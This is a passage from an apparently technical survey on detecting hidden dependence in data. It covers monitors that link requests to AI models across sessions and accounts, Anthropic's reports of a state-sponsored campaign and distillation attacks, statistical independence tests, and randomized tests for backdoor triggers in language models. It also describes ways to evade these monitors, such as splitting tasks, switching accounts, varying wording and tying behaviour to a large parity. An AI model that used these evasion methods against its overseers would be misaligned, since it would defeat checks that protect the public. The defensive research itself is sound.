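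Brown and colleagues tested the buffer on dangerous biology questions that a weak model had split into harmless-looking parts. They measured accuracy on the same scale as Dorigo, where guessing scores 0.5. Judging requests one at a time, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored 0.60, or 0.76 after training on similar examples. Adding the buffer raised the trained version's score to 0.79. With a larger model, Llama-3-70B, the buffer raised accuracy from 0.71 to 0.86, which suggests that connecting the requests takes a more capable model. Mixing in many harmless requests still increased false alarms considerably.

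A buffer can also fill up with near-copies of one request. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, avoid this by keeping an inventory. Experts first list the components that a given kind of attack requires. For each session, a language model then records which of these components the answers have supplied, as a row of ones and zeros. The inventory combines the rows with a logical "or",

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

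so a component counts once it has appeared in any session, and repeating it changes nothing. The monitor flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any attack.

In a test with 336 scenarios, judging each session separately detected 45% of the attacks. A buffer of the 20 most suspicious messages detected 72%, and the inventory detected 75%. Most of the improvement therefore came from linking sessions. The inventory held up better when the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times. Its detection rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the buffer's fell from 59% to 43%.

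The inventory detects only attacks whose components someone has listed in advance. It also never shrinks, so a harmless user who works on many technical subjects for years may collect the components of an attack. Adding harmless sessions had little effect on accuracy in the test, which did not cover years of use.

Giving a language model the full history at once is an unreliable alternative. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) found that this method's detection rate fell by about half on a harder set of attacks, even though the history fitted easily into the model's input. The detection rate with a 50-item buffer fell less. The study had only 54 scenarios in each set and tested one family of models.

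All these monitors would produce many false alarms in real use. About 95% of the inventory's alarms in the test were correct, but the test set had equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases. That works out to false alarms on about 4% of the harmless cases. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were planning an attack, only about one alarm in 500 would be genuine.

### Many accounts

An account-based monitor cannot combine requests that arrive through different accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations and succeeded against a handful of them. The group's software divided the attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and its operators claimed to be testing defenses. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because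 it was sustained. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation and banned the accounts it identified. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

In a second case, the individual prompts were harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training data. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy user could produce. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment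 methods, similar timing and related network addresses helped connect the accounts.

Anthropic has not published detection or false-alarm rates for this kind of monitoring. The May 2026 study by Brown and colleagues provides some from a simulation. Its monitor groups similar requests from all users, in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score, based on that conversation alone.
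2. A separate model turns the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The system compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster. It adds the request to the closest one, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or several suspicious requests have accumulated in the cluster, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

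If a million stored conversations are grouped into 1,000 clusters, comparing a new request with the cluster centers takes 1,000 comparisons instead of a million. For about 99% of requests, the wait was close to that of the ordinary monitor. The rest had to wait for the language model to read the evidence.

The researchers tested the monitor on cybersecurity tasks that an AI system had split among several accounts. They mixed the resulting conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones. A task counted as detected if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

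| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

With looser thresholds and 100 times as much harmless traffic, the cluster monitor detected 85% of the tasks at a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. The ordinary monitor had a false-alarm rate of 9% at the same detection rate. In the slowest cases, measured at the 99th percentile, the cluster monitor also reacted about 30% earlier, after about 25 harmful steps instead of 37. The researchers counted missed tasks as detected at their end, so this difference partly reflects the cluster monitor's higher detection rate.

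Brown and colleagues conclude that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. One would expect this, because more harmless requests then resemble the harmful ones by chance and are clustered with them. In the published figures, the detection rate clearly falls as traffic grows, but the gap between the monitors does not clearly shrink. It was 6 to 12 percentage points with 10 times as much harmless traffic and about 11 points with 100 times as much.

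False alarms remain a problem in either case. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, a classifier would cause about 400 wrong refusals in a stream of 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful conversations. Real traffic probably contains a far smaller share of attacks.

Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that differences in wording could scatter related requests over neighboring clusters, and ambiguous old requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to draw evidence from several nearby clusters and remove duplicates. The testers also showed that the monitor was useful against ordinary attempts to trick a model in a single conversation, because people reuse variations of the same trick in new sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity in other sessions increased, but not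 as the conversation itself grew beyond the first few thousand tokens.

As in Dorigo's simulated particle collisions, combining records helps only if they have something in common. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who works hard to disguise the individual tasks can still avoid detection.

### The privacy objection

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". This objection is stronger for monitors that keep records, mostly of people who have done nothing wrong. An exchange classifier can discard each exchange after classifying it, but a buffer keeps a person's most suspicious requests, and the cluster monitor compares everyone's conversations with everyone else's.

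A company does not always have to store full conversations. Isak and Dressman's inventory needs only a row of ones and zeros for each user, although a language model still has to read every answer to fill it in. The cluster monitor needs more, because the language model has to read the suspicious conversations. A company can restrict who may see them and delete them after a fixed time. But if it deletes everything after 30 days, it cannot connect two halves of a task that are two months apart.

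Monitoring can also expose people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that several Chinese AI companies passed their users' conversations to Claude, apparently without telling those users. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Anthropic found this information while investigating the accounts that had relayed it. Automatic screening can reduce how much of this material employees read, but they still have to look at some of it to investigate a coordinated campaign.

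### Wrong links and missing links

Similar requests can come from unrelated people. Thirty students working on the same security exercise could easily look like a coordinated attack, because suspicion scores for requests about the same subject tend to rise together. If 5% of harmless requests got a moderately high score and the scores were independent, a group of ten harmless requests would contain five or more high scores only about once in 16,000 groups. Because the scores within a cluster are correlated, such groups are more common than that.

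Technical links between accounts can mislead in the same way, because requests that share a network address or access key may have different purposes. Anthropic found that one pool of fraudulent accounts carried requests from several companies. Resellers of access to Claude also mix such traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and some resellers use access keys stolen from legitimate businesses.

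Requiring several kinds of evidence and using a mild response can limit the damage from wrongly linking accounts. The cluster monitor can only allow or refuse the current request, so a mistake doesn't close anyone's account. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious activity to a specific organization before taking broad action, and can ask users to verify their identity. Verification lets wrongly suspected users clear themselves, but it requires them to give the company more personal information.

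Some accounts have no visible link to each other. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool. In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues argue that each new account takes money and effort, that stricter identity checks would increase both, and that frequent switching may itself look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or network address, which are harder to change than a user name, but they haven't tested this.

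Grouping requests by content doesn't require knowing who owns each account, as long as the requests resemble one another, but it cannot connect requests sent to different companies. Anthropic shares technical signs of coordinated activity with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. To detect a task split among several companies' models, the companies might have to compare the requests themselves, which would mean sharing many more people's conversations outside the company that received them.

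## General tests for dependence and what they cost

Each check in the previous sections suits one kind of data, such as packet delays, sensor readings or requests to a model. Statisticians have developed general tests that work on almost any table of records. These tests require less knowledge of how the data arise, but usually more records than a check for one known relation. The number of records needed rises with the number of columns that the relation may involve.

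### Shuffling one column

Suppose a monitor tests whether two yes/no columns, A and B, are related. It counts the records in which they agree, shuffles only the values of B, and counts again. Shuffling leaves both marginal distributions unchanged and removes any relation between the columns. After 999 shuffles, the monitor has 1,000 counts, including the original. The p-value is the share of those counts that are at least as high as the original, and the monitor raises an alarm if the p-value is 5% or less.

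If A and B are independent, every order of B is equally likely, so the original count is no more likely than any shuffled one to be among the highest 5%. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% for any number of records. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (*Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, 2022) point out that this holds whatever statistic the monitor computes, so its designer can choose the statistic purely for its detection rate.

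Suppose two fair columns agree with 55% probability on each of 1,080 records. If one column is shuffled, the number of agreements averages 540 with a standard deviation of 16, and it reaches 567 about 5% of the time. Without shuffling, the number averages 594 with almost the same spread, and it falls below 567 about 5% of the time. A threshold of 567 therefore gives about 5% false alarms and 5% misses. Testing for too little agreement as well as too much takes about 1,300 records for the same error rates. If the columns agree only 51% of the time, even the one-sided test needs about 27,000 records, because the excess over 50% is a fifth as large and takes 25 times as much data to detect.

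The test finds only relations that affect its statistic. A test based on correlation misses a U-shaped relation, and it would miss the attack on forecast errors, in which the sizes of the errors are related but their signs are random. Testing columns in pairs also misses an exclusive-or relation among three columns. A monitor can detect that relation by treating two of the columns as a single column with four possible values and shuffling the third against it.

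The test also assumes that the order of the records doesn't matter. Two unrelated sensors whose readings drift slowly can match for long stretches by chance, far more than their shuffled versions do, and the test then raises a false alarm. A common remedy is to shift one column in time by a random amount instead of shuffling it, which largely preserves the drift within each column.

### Kernel measures

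A kernel is a function that measures how similar two values are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

which is 1 for equal values and falls toward zero as they move apart. The width ℓ determines how quickly it falls.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether records with similar values in column A also tend to have similar values in column B. The monitor first computes the similarity of every pair of records in A and arranges the results in a table. It does the same for B, then adjusts both tables so that every row and column averages zero. The measure is

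HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ

where K̃ᵢⱼ and L̃ᵢⱼ are the adjusted similarities of records i and j in A and B. Shuffling B and recomputing the sum gives the alarm threshold.

For two balanced yes/no columns, with a similarity of 1 for equal values and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals (agreement rate − 0.5)². It is 0.0025 at both 55% and 45% agreement, so the test needs the same 1,300 records as the two-sided count.

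HSIC is more useful for continuous data. With a Gaussian kernel, its long-run value is zero only if the columns are independent, so with enough records it detects every kind of relation, including U-shaped ones. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) notes that shuffling controls its false-alarm rate at every sample size. But detecting a relation can take a great many records. A wide kernel averages out a relation that changes direction over short distances, while a narrow one leaves few records that count as similar. The tables also grow with the square of the sample size, so for 100,000 records each has 10 billion entries.

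Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two samples, such as normal records x and suspect records y:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

The first two terms are the average similarities within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between the two samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms cancel. The monitor can set the threshold by pooling the records and redrawing the two samples, as Kulinski and colleagues do for sensors. MMD doesn't require the columns to be independent in normal data, so it can detect lost dependence as well as added dependence.

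MMD is a joint check if its kernel multiplies the similarities of individual columns, but only a marginal check if it adds them. In the two-column example, A and B are independent in the normal data and always agree in the altered data. Adding makes the similarity of two records the number of columns in which they match. This averages 1 both within each sample and between the two, so MMD is zero and the test misses the change. Multiplying makes the similarity 1 if the records match in both columns and 0 otherwise. The average is then 1/4 within the normal data, 1/2 within the altered data and 1/4 between the two, so MMD² is 1/4.

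A Gaussian kernel on whole records multiplies the similarities of the columns, so it covers relations among any number of columns, but it gives less weight to those that involve more columns. Suppose there are 20 yes/no columns coded as 1 and −1, and ℓ is set to the typical distance between two records, as many users do. Each additional column in a relation then reduces its weight to about 1/40 of what it was. A change in the relation among three columns therefore counts about 1/1,600 as much as an equally large change in one column, and noise can easily hide it.

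### A classifier that separates normal from suspect data

Another general test trains a classifier to tell normal records from suspect ones. The monitor mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on half of the mixture and measures its accuracy on the other half. If the two kinds of record have the same distribution, the accuracy differs from 50% only by chance. With 1,000 records in the second half, this chance variation has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. If there is no normal sample, the monitor can make one by shuffling a column of the suspect data.

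Even a good classifier may be only slightly better than guessing. If A and B agree in 50% of normal records and 55% of suspect ones, the best rule is to call a record suspect whenever they agree. It classifies 55% of the suspect records and 50% of the normal ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 52.5%. Detecting this advantage with 5% false alarms and 5% misses requires about 4,300 test records, in addition to the training records.

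The table compares the requirements for this example. MMD uses the kernel that requires a match in both columns.

| Test | What it looks for | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement count with shuffling | Too much agreement | 1,080 |
| HSIC | Any relation between A and B | 1,300 |
| MMD | Any difference between the samples | 3,400 normal and 3,400 suspect |
| Classifier | Any difference it can learn | 2,200 normal and 2,200 suspect, plus training data |

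MMD needs more data than the classifier's test half because it also covers changes in A or B alone. The classifier has to rule out those changes during training.

A classifier can detect only the kinds of dependence it can learn. One that adds up a separate score for each column checks only marginals, like MMD with the first kernel above. A decision tree can represent an exclusive-or, but the usual training method adds one column at a time, choosing the one that helps most at that step. No single column of an exclusive-or helps on its own, so the method may never choose the columns it needs.

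Classifiers are still attractive for images and text, where nobody can list the relevant variables in advance. They also give each record a score, which helps an investigator decide where to look first. But an alarm shows only that the samples differ, and the difference may be irrelevant. For example, if all the normal photographs are from last year and the suspect ones are from this year, a good classifier may learn to recognize images from a new phone camera.

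### Testing many pairs

With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If none of the features are related and the monitor tests every pair at the 1% level, it will raise about 50 false alarms. Testing every triple will raise about 1,600.

A Bonferroni correction to 5% overall sets the threshold for each pair at about 0.001%. Detecting one pair of fair columns that agree 55% of the time then takes about 3,500 records instead of 1,080. Detecting an equally strong exclusive-or relation in one triple takes about 4,400. The data needed to find a single relation of a given strength therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates, as in the search for pairs of trigger phrases.

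Shuffling becomes slow at such strict thresholds. The lowest p-value that 999 shuffles can produce is 0.1%, so a threshold of 0.001% takes about 99,000 shuffles per pair, or about 490 million recounts for all pairs. A faster method shuffles every column separately, recomputes all 4,950 counts and keeps only the highest. Repeating this 1,000 times takes about 5 million recounts and gives the value that the highest count exceeds 5% of the time when no columns are related.

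If a person reviews every alarm, a few false ones may be acceptable. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, for example to 10%. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last one that is at most 10% times its rank divided by m, and raises an alarm for that test and all those before it. This makes detection easier when many pairs are related. For a single planted pair, the threshold is still 10% divided by m, so the procedure has little advantage over Bonferroni.

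### How the data requirement grows with the order

An adversary can also spread a small amount of dependence over many pairs. O'Donnell and Zhao (2018), in *On closeness to k-wise uniformity*, studied how many records a test needs in the worst case. A distribution over n bits is k-wise uniform if any k of the bits look like independent fair coin tosses. The test has to distinguish such distributions from those at least δ away from all of them in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

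| What the test covers | Records known to be enough | Records that any test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single bits | log n / δ² | |
| Pairs | n² / δ² | n / δ² |
| Groups of k, for k above 2 | nᵏ / δ² | n^((k−1)/2) / δ |

The table omits constant factors, and the last lower bound comes from earlier work. For 100 bits and a fixed δ, log n is about 5, n² is 10,000 and n³ is a million. The two columns are far apart for pairs and bigger groups, so better tests may exist. O'Donnell and Zhao found one for the case where all n bits of the normal data are independent fair coin tosses. It needs about n^(k/2) records, which for pairs matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. *A List of Complexity Bounds for Property Testing by Quantum Sample-to-Query Lifting* (2025) uses the lower bound for pairs to show that even a quantum computer with direct access to the source of the data would need on the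 order of √n queries.

These numbers are so much higher than the 3,500 records for a single pair because small biases add up. O'Donnell and Zhao proved that even if no group of up to k bits has a bias above ε, the distribution can still be about n^(k/2) × ε away from every k-wise uniform one. For example, if no pair among 100 bits agrees more than 50.05% of the time, a bias of 0.001, the distribution can still be about 0.1 away from every pairwise uniform one, ignoring constants. Detecting a single pair with that bias would take more than 10 million records, even without correcting for multiple tests. O'Donnell and Zhao's test adds up the squared biases of all groups, so it can detect a pattern in which no single pair is significant.

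### Testing a relation given a third quantity

Many monitors must test whether two quantities are related beyond what a third explains. For example, two pumps may both vibrate more on hot days, and the monitor must check whether their vibrations still rise and fall together on days with the same temperature. If they don't, the vibrations X and Y are conditionally independent given the temperature Z.

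Shuffling Y doesn't work here, because it also removes the relation that temperature causes. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019) proves that no general replacement exists when Z is continuous. If a test raises false alarms at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, then it detects dependence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which they are not. Such a test is no better than raising alarms at random, however many records it uses.

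He and colleagues illustrate the reason with an example. Take the thirtieth decimal digit of Z, and let X and Y each be this digit plus independent noise. With their noise level, X and Y have a correlation of about 0.89, and Z appears irrelevant to both. But the exact value of Z determines the digit, and given the digit, X and Y are independent. An alarm would therefore be false, even though the data look just like data in which X and Y are dependent given Z.

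Every real relation has look-alikes of this kind, because the later digits of Z can encode information about X without noticeably changing Z. A test that detected the relation would also have to raise alarms on the look-alikes, but it is allowed to do that at most 5% of the time. A test could check the thirtieth digit, but the information could be in infinitely many other places and codes. Shah and Peters also showed that some dependent distributions are well separated from every conditionally independent one. The difficulty therefore comes from the endless variety of look-alikes, and would remain even if the monitor had to detect only strong relations.

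The theorem also covers tests of whether a conditional distribution has changed between two data sets. Testing one sensor's readings given the others is an example, so it always depends on some assumption about normal readings.

### Assumptions that restore power

If Z takes only a few values, the monitor can shuffle Y separately within each group of records that have the same Z. Kim and colleagues showed that how well this works depends on how often values of Z repeat. With 1,000 records and ten equally common values, each group has about 100 records. With a million equally common values, the same 1,000 records contain on average only about 0.5 pairs that share a value of Z, and testing is practically as hopeless as when Z is continuous.

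The distribution of X given Z may also be known exactly, for instance because the defender assigned X by a known random rule. The monitor can then draw new values of X from that distribution for each Z, recompute its statistic and compare the result with the original value. This works like shuffling and controls the false alarm rate at every sample size.

A weaker assumption is that the distributions of X and Y change only gradually with Z. Records with similar temperatures can then be treated almost as if their temperatures were the same, so the monitor can sort records into narrow temperature bins and shuffle within each bin. Wide bins cause false alarms because temperature still varies inside them, while narrow bins contain few records to compare. More data can make false alarms harder to avoid, because the test becomes sensitive to small temperature differences within a bin. To address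 this, Kim and colleagues shuffle within narrow bins but compute the statistic over wider ones.

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) reduced the bins to two records each in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. In one version, the monitor sorts the records by Z, pairs up neighbors and counts the pairs in which the record with the higher X also has the higher Y. If X and Y are independent given Z, about half of the pairs will meet this condition. With 1,000 records there are 500 pairs, and a count of 269 or more would be significant at the 5% level. The researchers proved that, under their smoothness conditions, bins this small reduce power by at most a constant factor compared with the best possible test.

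Shah and Peters proposed the generalized covariance measure (GCM), which relies on good predictions. One model predicts X from Z and another predicts Y from Z. The monitor multiplies the two prediction errors for each record to get R, then computes

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If X and Y are independent given Z, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The approximation requires the product of the two models' mean squared errors, measured against the true averages of X and Y given Z, to shrink faster than 1/n. With 10,000 records, both errors should be well below 0.01 if X and Y have a variance of 1.

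The measure misses relations that cancel out on average. In one of He and colleagues' examples, X and Y rise together for some values of Z and move in opposite directions for others, so the average of R is zero however many records there are. Weighting the values of Z differently can reveal the relation, but the monitor needs suitable weights.

### A weaker guarantee, and failures in practice

Most tests in use have a weaker guarantee than Shah and Peters's theorem requires. For each conditionally independent distribution, the false-alarm rate eventually falls to 5% or below as the sample grows, but there need not be one sample size that is large enough for all of them. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no such test can eventually detect every conditional relation. The question had been open until then, since two earlier papers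 had claimed the opposite but their proofs were wrong. For any such test and any threshold above 5%, such as 5.1%, there are dependent distributions on which the test's long-run detection rate stays below that threshold.

The weaker promise does leave room for a useful test. Sutherland constructed one whose detection rate approaches

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ)

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate, Δ the strength of the conditional relation and δ a threshold that the user chooses. With α at 5%, the test eventually detects every relation with a strength of at least δ, and 14.5% of those one tenth as strong. Lowering δ as data accumulate would eventually catch every relation, but there would then be a conditionally independent distribution on which the false-alarm rate repeatedly comes close to 100%.

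He and colleagues argue that these tests fail so often in practice because of errors in predicting X and Y from Z, not because of hidden decimal places. If both models make similar mistakes at the same temperatures, their errors rise and fall together, and the test registers a relation between X and Y even if none exists. In a simulation where the same features of Z affected both the averages and the relation to be detected, a widely used kernel test had a false-alarm rate of 21%. With separate features, the rate was 10%, twice the usual target of 5%, and the test missed 8% of the real relations.

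Collecting more records for the test, but not for training the models, makes this worse. The error from imperfect predictions stays the same while the alarm threshold falls in proportion to 1/n, so the test eventually raises an alarm every time. The models have to improve as the test sample grows. In another simulation, false alarms stayed under control when the models were trained on 1,000 records, but not always when they were trained on 200. Choosing the kernel with the highest apparent power also increased false alarms, because that kernel often picked up the prediction errors.

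The limit on prediction intervals that Barber and colleagues proved has a similar cause. If patients are described by continuous measurements, no two are exactly alike, so no method can verify its coverage for one exact kind of patient without assuming that similar patients respond similarly. Kim and colleagues built on Barber's work in their own version of the hardness theorem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* covers both problems and remedies both by grouping similar cases into bins.

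### When computing is the limit

Sometimes the data contain more than enough evidence of dependence, but no known method finds it in a reasonable time. The standard example is learning parity with noise. Each record has n random bits and a label. The label shows whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the bits is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong.

If all the labels were right, each record would be an equation, and slightly more than n records would identify the hidden set. For 1,000 bits, solving the equations takes about a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 1,900 records still contain enough information, but nothing marks which labels are wrong. One method is to pick 1,000 records at random and solve them as if all their labels were right, which is true about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵ tries. For 100 bits, the same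 method succeeds about once in 38,000 tries and takes little time.

Trying every possible set takes 2ⁿ steps. According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), the best known general algorithm needs about 2^(n/log n) steps and as many records, and a variant that needs only slightly more than n records takes longer. Very low noise makes the problem easy. According to *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026), researchers can solve it in polynomial time up to an error rate of around (log n)/n. No polynomial-time method is known at (log² n)/n.

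The problem is also easier if the hidden set is small, as *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) notes. A monitor can check all 166 million triples among 1,000 columns, but there are more than 10⁴¹ groups of 20. An adversary can therefore defeat any search through groups by tying a behavior to the parity of a large set of bits. A trained classifier would not help either if the problem is as hard as researchers believe.

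This belief rests mostly on decades of failed attempts. A proof also shows that an efficient method for extremely noisy labels would solve the hardest cases of a related problem in coding theory. But *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes that problem as only mildly hard, because a quasi-polynomial algorithm for it already exists.

Auditing a model's error rates over many subgroups is a similar problem. If people have 50 yes/no attributes and a subgroup can require yes, no or either for each one, there are about 7 × 10²³ subgroups. About 18,000 records are enough to estimate, to within one percentage point and with 95% confidence, what share of all people belong to one given subgroup and receive a wrong decision. For all subgroups at once, 290,000 records are enough, but no computer can go through all the subgroups one by one.

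Kearns and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally equivalent to finding a simple rule that predicts labels slightly better than a constant guess. The two problems are linked because a rule that predicts the model's errors from people's attributes describes a subgroup with an unusual error rate, and any such subgroup can be turned into a rule. Finding such a rule is hard in the worst case, even when the rules are very simple. In practice, auditors can use ordinary learning methods, which often find these subgroups, but a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

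In the most extreme case, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a behavior that no efficient test can detect.

### Which hardness assumptions still hold

One assumption behind many results on computing time fell in October 2026. The exponential time hypothesis concerned 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes/no variables can satisfy a list of simple conditions at the same time. It held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refute this with a running time of

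2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n but faster than n raised to any fixed power below 1, such as n^0.99, so the satisfiability hypothesis, an older and weaker assumption from 1990, is not refuted. Brunner and colleagues showed that many of the affected lower bounds also hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

The refutation does not directly affect what monitors can compute. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no different from exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, far more than any computer can store. The refutation also leaves the assumption about noisy parity intact, because the best algorithms for that problem were already slightly faster than exponential.

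The worst-case results on auditing depend on assumptions at least as strong as P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems can't be solved efficiently even though their solutions are easy to check. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported on November 28 that the question was still publicly open. If P = NP, noisy parity and subgroup audits of this kind have polynomial-time algorithms, though these might be too slow to use, and the cryptographic assumptions behind undetectable planted behavior are false. A proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether noisy parity is hard, because it would only show that the hardest cases of some problems are hard, while the noisy parity assumption is about typical random cases.

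## Secret checks, and removing the dependence instead of detecting it

No monitor can test every combination of quantities, but some defenses do not need to. A defender can keep part of the check secret, so that an adaptive adversary does not know which relations between quantities to preserve. A defender who controls the inputs can set a suspected condition and see what changes. A defender who controls the channel can scramble details that might carry a signal, without needing to know whether they do.

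### A secret subset of features

Image forensics checks whether someone has edited a photograph. Editing disturbs the relations between neighboring pixels, so detectors often use features from steganalysis. These features are public, so an adversary can make further small changes to an edited image until the detector classifies it as unedited.

Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, proposed that the analyst draw a random subset of the features, train the detector on those alone and keep the choice secret. In their theoretical model, the features follow a bell curve in many dimensions, with average u for edited images, −u for originals and covariance matrix Σ for both. The accuracy of the full detector depends on

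z = √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u)

which is the distance, in standard deviations, between an average edited image and the detector's threshold. Without an attack, the detector misses a share Φ(−z) of edited images, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A random subset reduces z to √η × z, where η is the share of uᵀΣ⁻¹u that the subset retains. If the features are independent and equally informative, η is simply the share of features in the subset.

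The adversary knows everything except the subset, and therefore attacks the full detector. An attack of strength α = 1 moves the image exactly to the full detector's threshold, and a higher α moves it further. For independent features with equal variance, the subset detector's z becomes

z_att = −z(α − 1) / √(1/η + α² − 2α)

With 300 equally informative features, z = 4 and α = 1.2, the formulas give these miss rates:

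| Features used | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.003% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 71% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 15% | 58% |

With independent features, secrecy can bring the miss rate under attack down toward 50%, but no lower. Correlated features are better for the defender. The full detector's weights depend on how each feature varies with the others, so different weights suit a small subset of the features. A change aimed at the full detector then points in the wrong direction for the subset. In simulations, the miss rate under attack fell faster with correlated features as the subset shrank, then rose again toward 50% once too few features remained to recognize edited images.

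Chen and colleagues tested the idea with the 686 pixel-difference features of Pevný and colleagues. They trained detectors for two kinds of editing, a local contrast enhancement and a smoothing filter, on 1,400 photographs and tested them on 600 others. Detectors using all 686 features made no errors without an attack but missed every attacked image. Detectors using 20 random features missed 1.3% of the contrast-enhanced images and none of the smoothed ones without an attack. Under attack, they missed 36% to 55% of the contrast-enhanced images and 29% to 59% of the smoothed ones, depending on the attack's strength. False alarms stayed close to zero, and using fewer features also reduced the computing needed.

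A monitor that misses a third or more of attacked images is still weak, though the researchers argue that it may deter an adversary who has to be sure of success. There are more than 10³⁸ possible subsets of 20 features, but an adversary can target the average of many random-subset detectors instead of guessing the right one. In the researchers' test, this attack worked about as well as attacking the full detector, though less well for the smoothing filter. They also assume that the adversary cannot submit images and see the verdicts, which could gradually reveal the subset.

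A follow-up by Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues (2019), *Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors*, applied the method to features from neural networks. Random selection again made attacks designed for the original detector less likely to work. But in some cases, retraining the detector or changing its architecture was enough without random selection.

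Secrecy also cannot add information that the features lack. An adversary who keeps the joint distribution of all 686 features normal passes every detector built on a subset of them. In the two-column example, a monitor that secretly chooses between column A and column B is still a marginal check, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

### Setting the condition oneself

Suppose a model that writes code makes security mistakes in 8% of its answers when the prompt mentions a certain company and in 2% otherwise. The company's name may be a trigger, or its customers may ask for programs that are harder to secure. We can't tell which from existing records unless they include everything else that differs between the two groups of prompts.

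A developer can test whether the name causes the difference by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether to add the name, and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The coin toss doesn't depend on the kind of program, so only the name differs systematically between the groups. If the difference remains, the name causes it. About 280 answers per group are enough to detect a difference of this size with a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate.

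Random assignment also avoids the limitation in Shah and Peters's theorem on conditional independence, because the developer knows the probability that the name appears, having set it to one half regardless of the rest of the prompt.

The method also works on machines. An operator who suspects that a pump's vibration sensor is replaying old readings can toss a coin at ten set times to decide whether to slow the pump. A working sensor's readings will follow the tosses, while replayed readings will match all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts.

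Language models are especially convenient to test because a developer can ask the same model the same question under different conditions. In 2026, Nief and colleagues gave their student model, which preferred wolves, a system prompt with a different name, and the preference almost disappeared. The model's weights hadn't changed, so the new prompt caused the difference. But they knew which name to try because they had used it in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger scanner ends with a similar comparison, and most of its work is finding candidates to compare.

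### How many random trials are enough

If nobody knows the condition, the developer can vary the context at random and hope to meet it. When the condition has probability p, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

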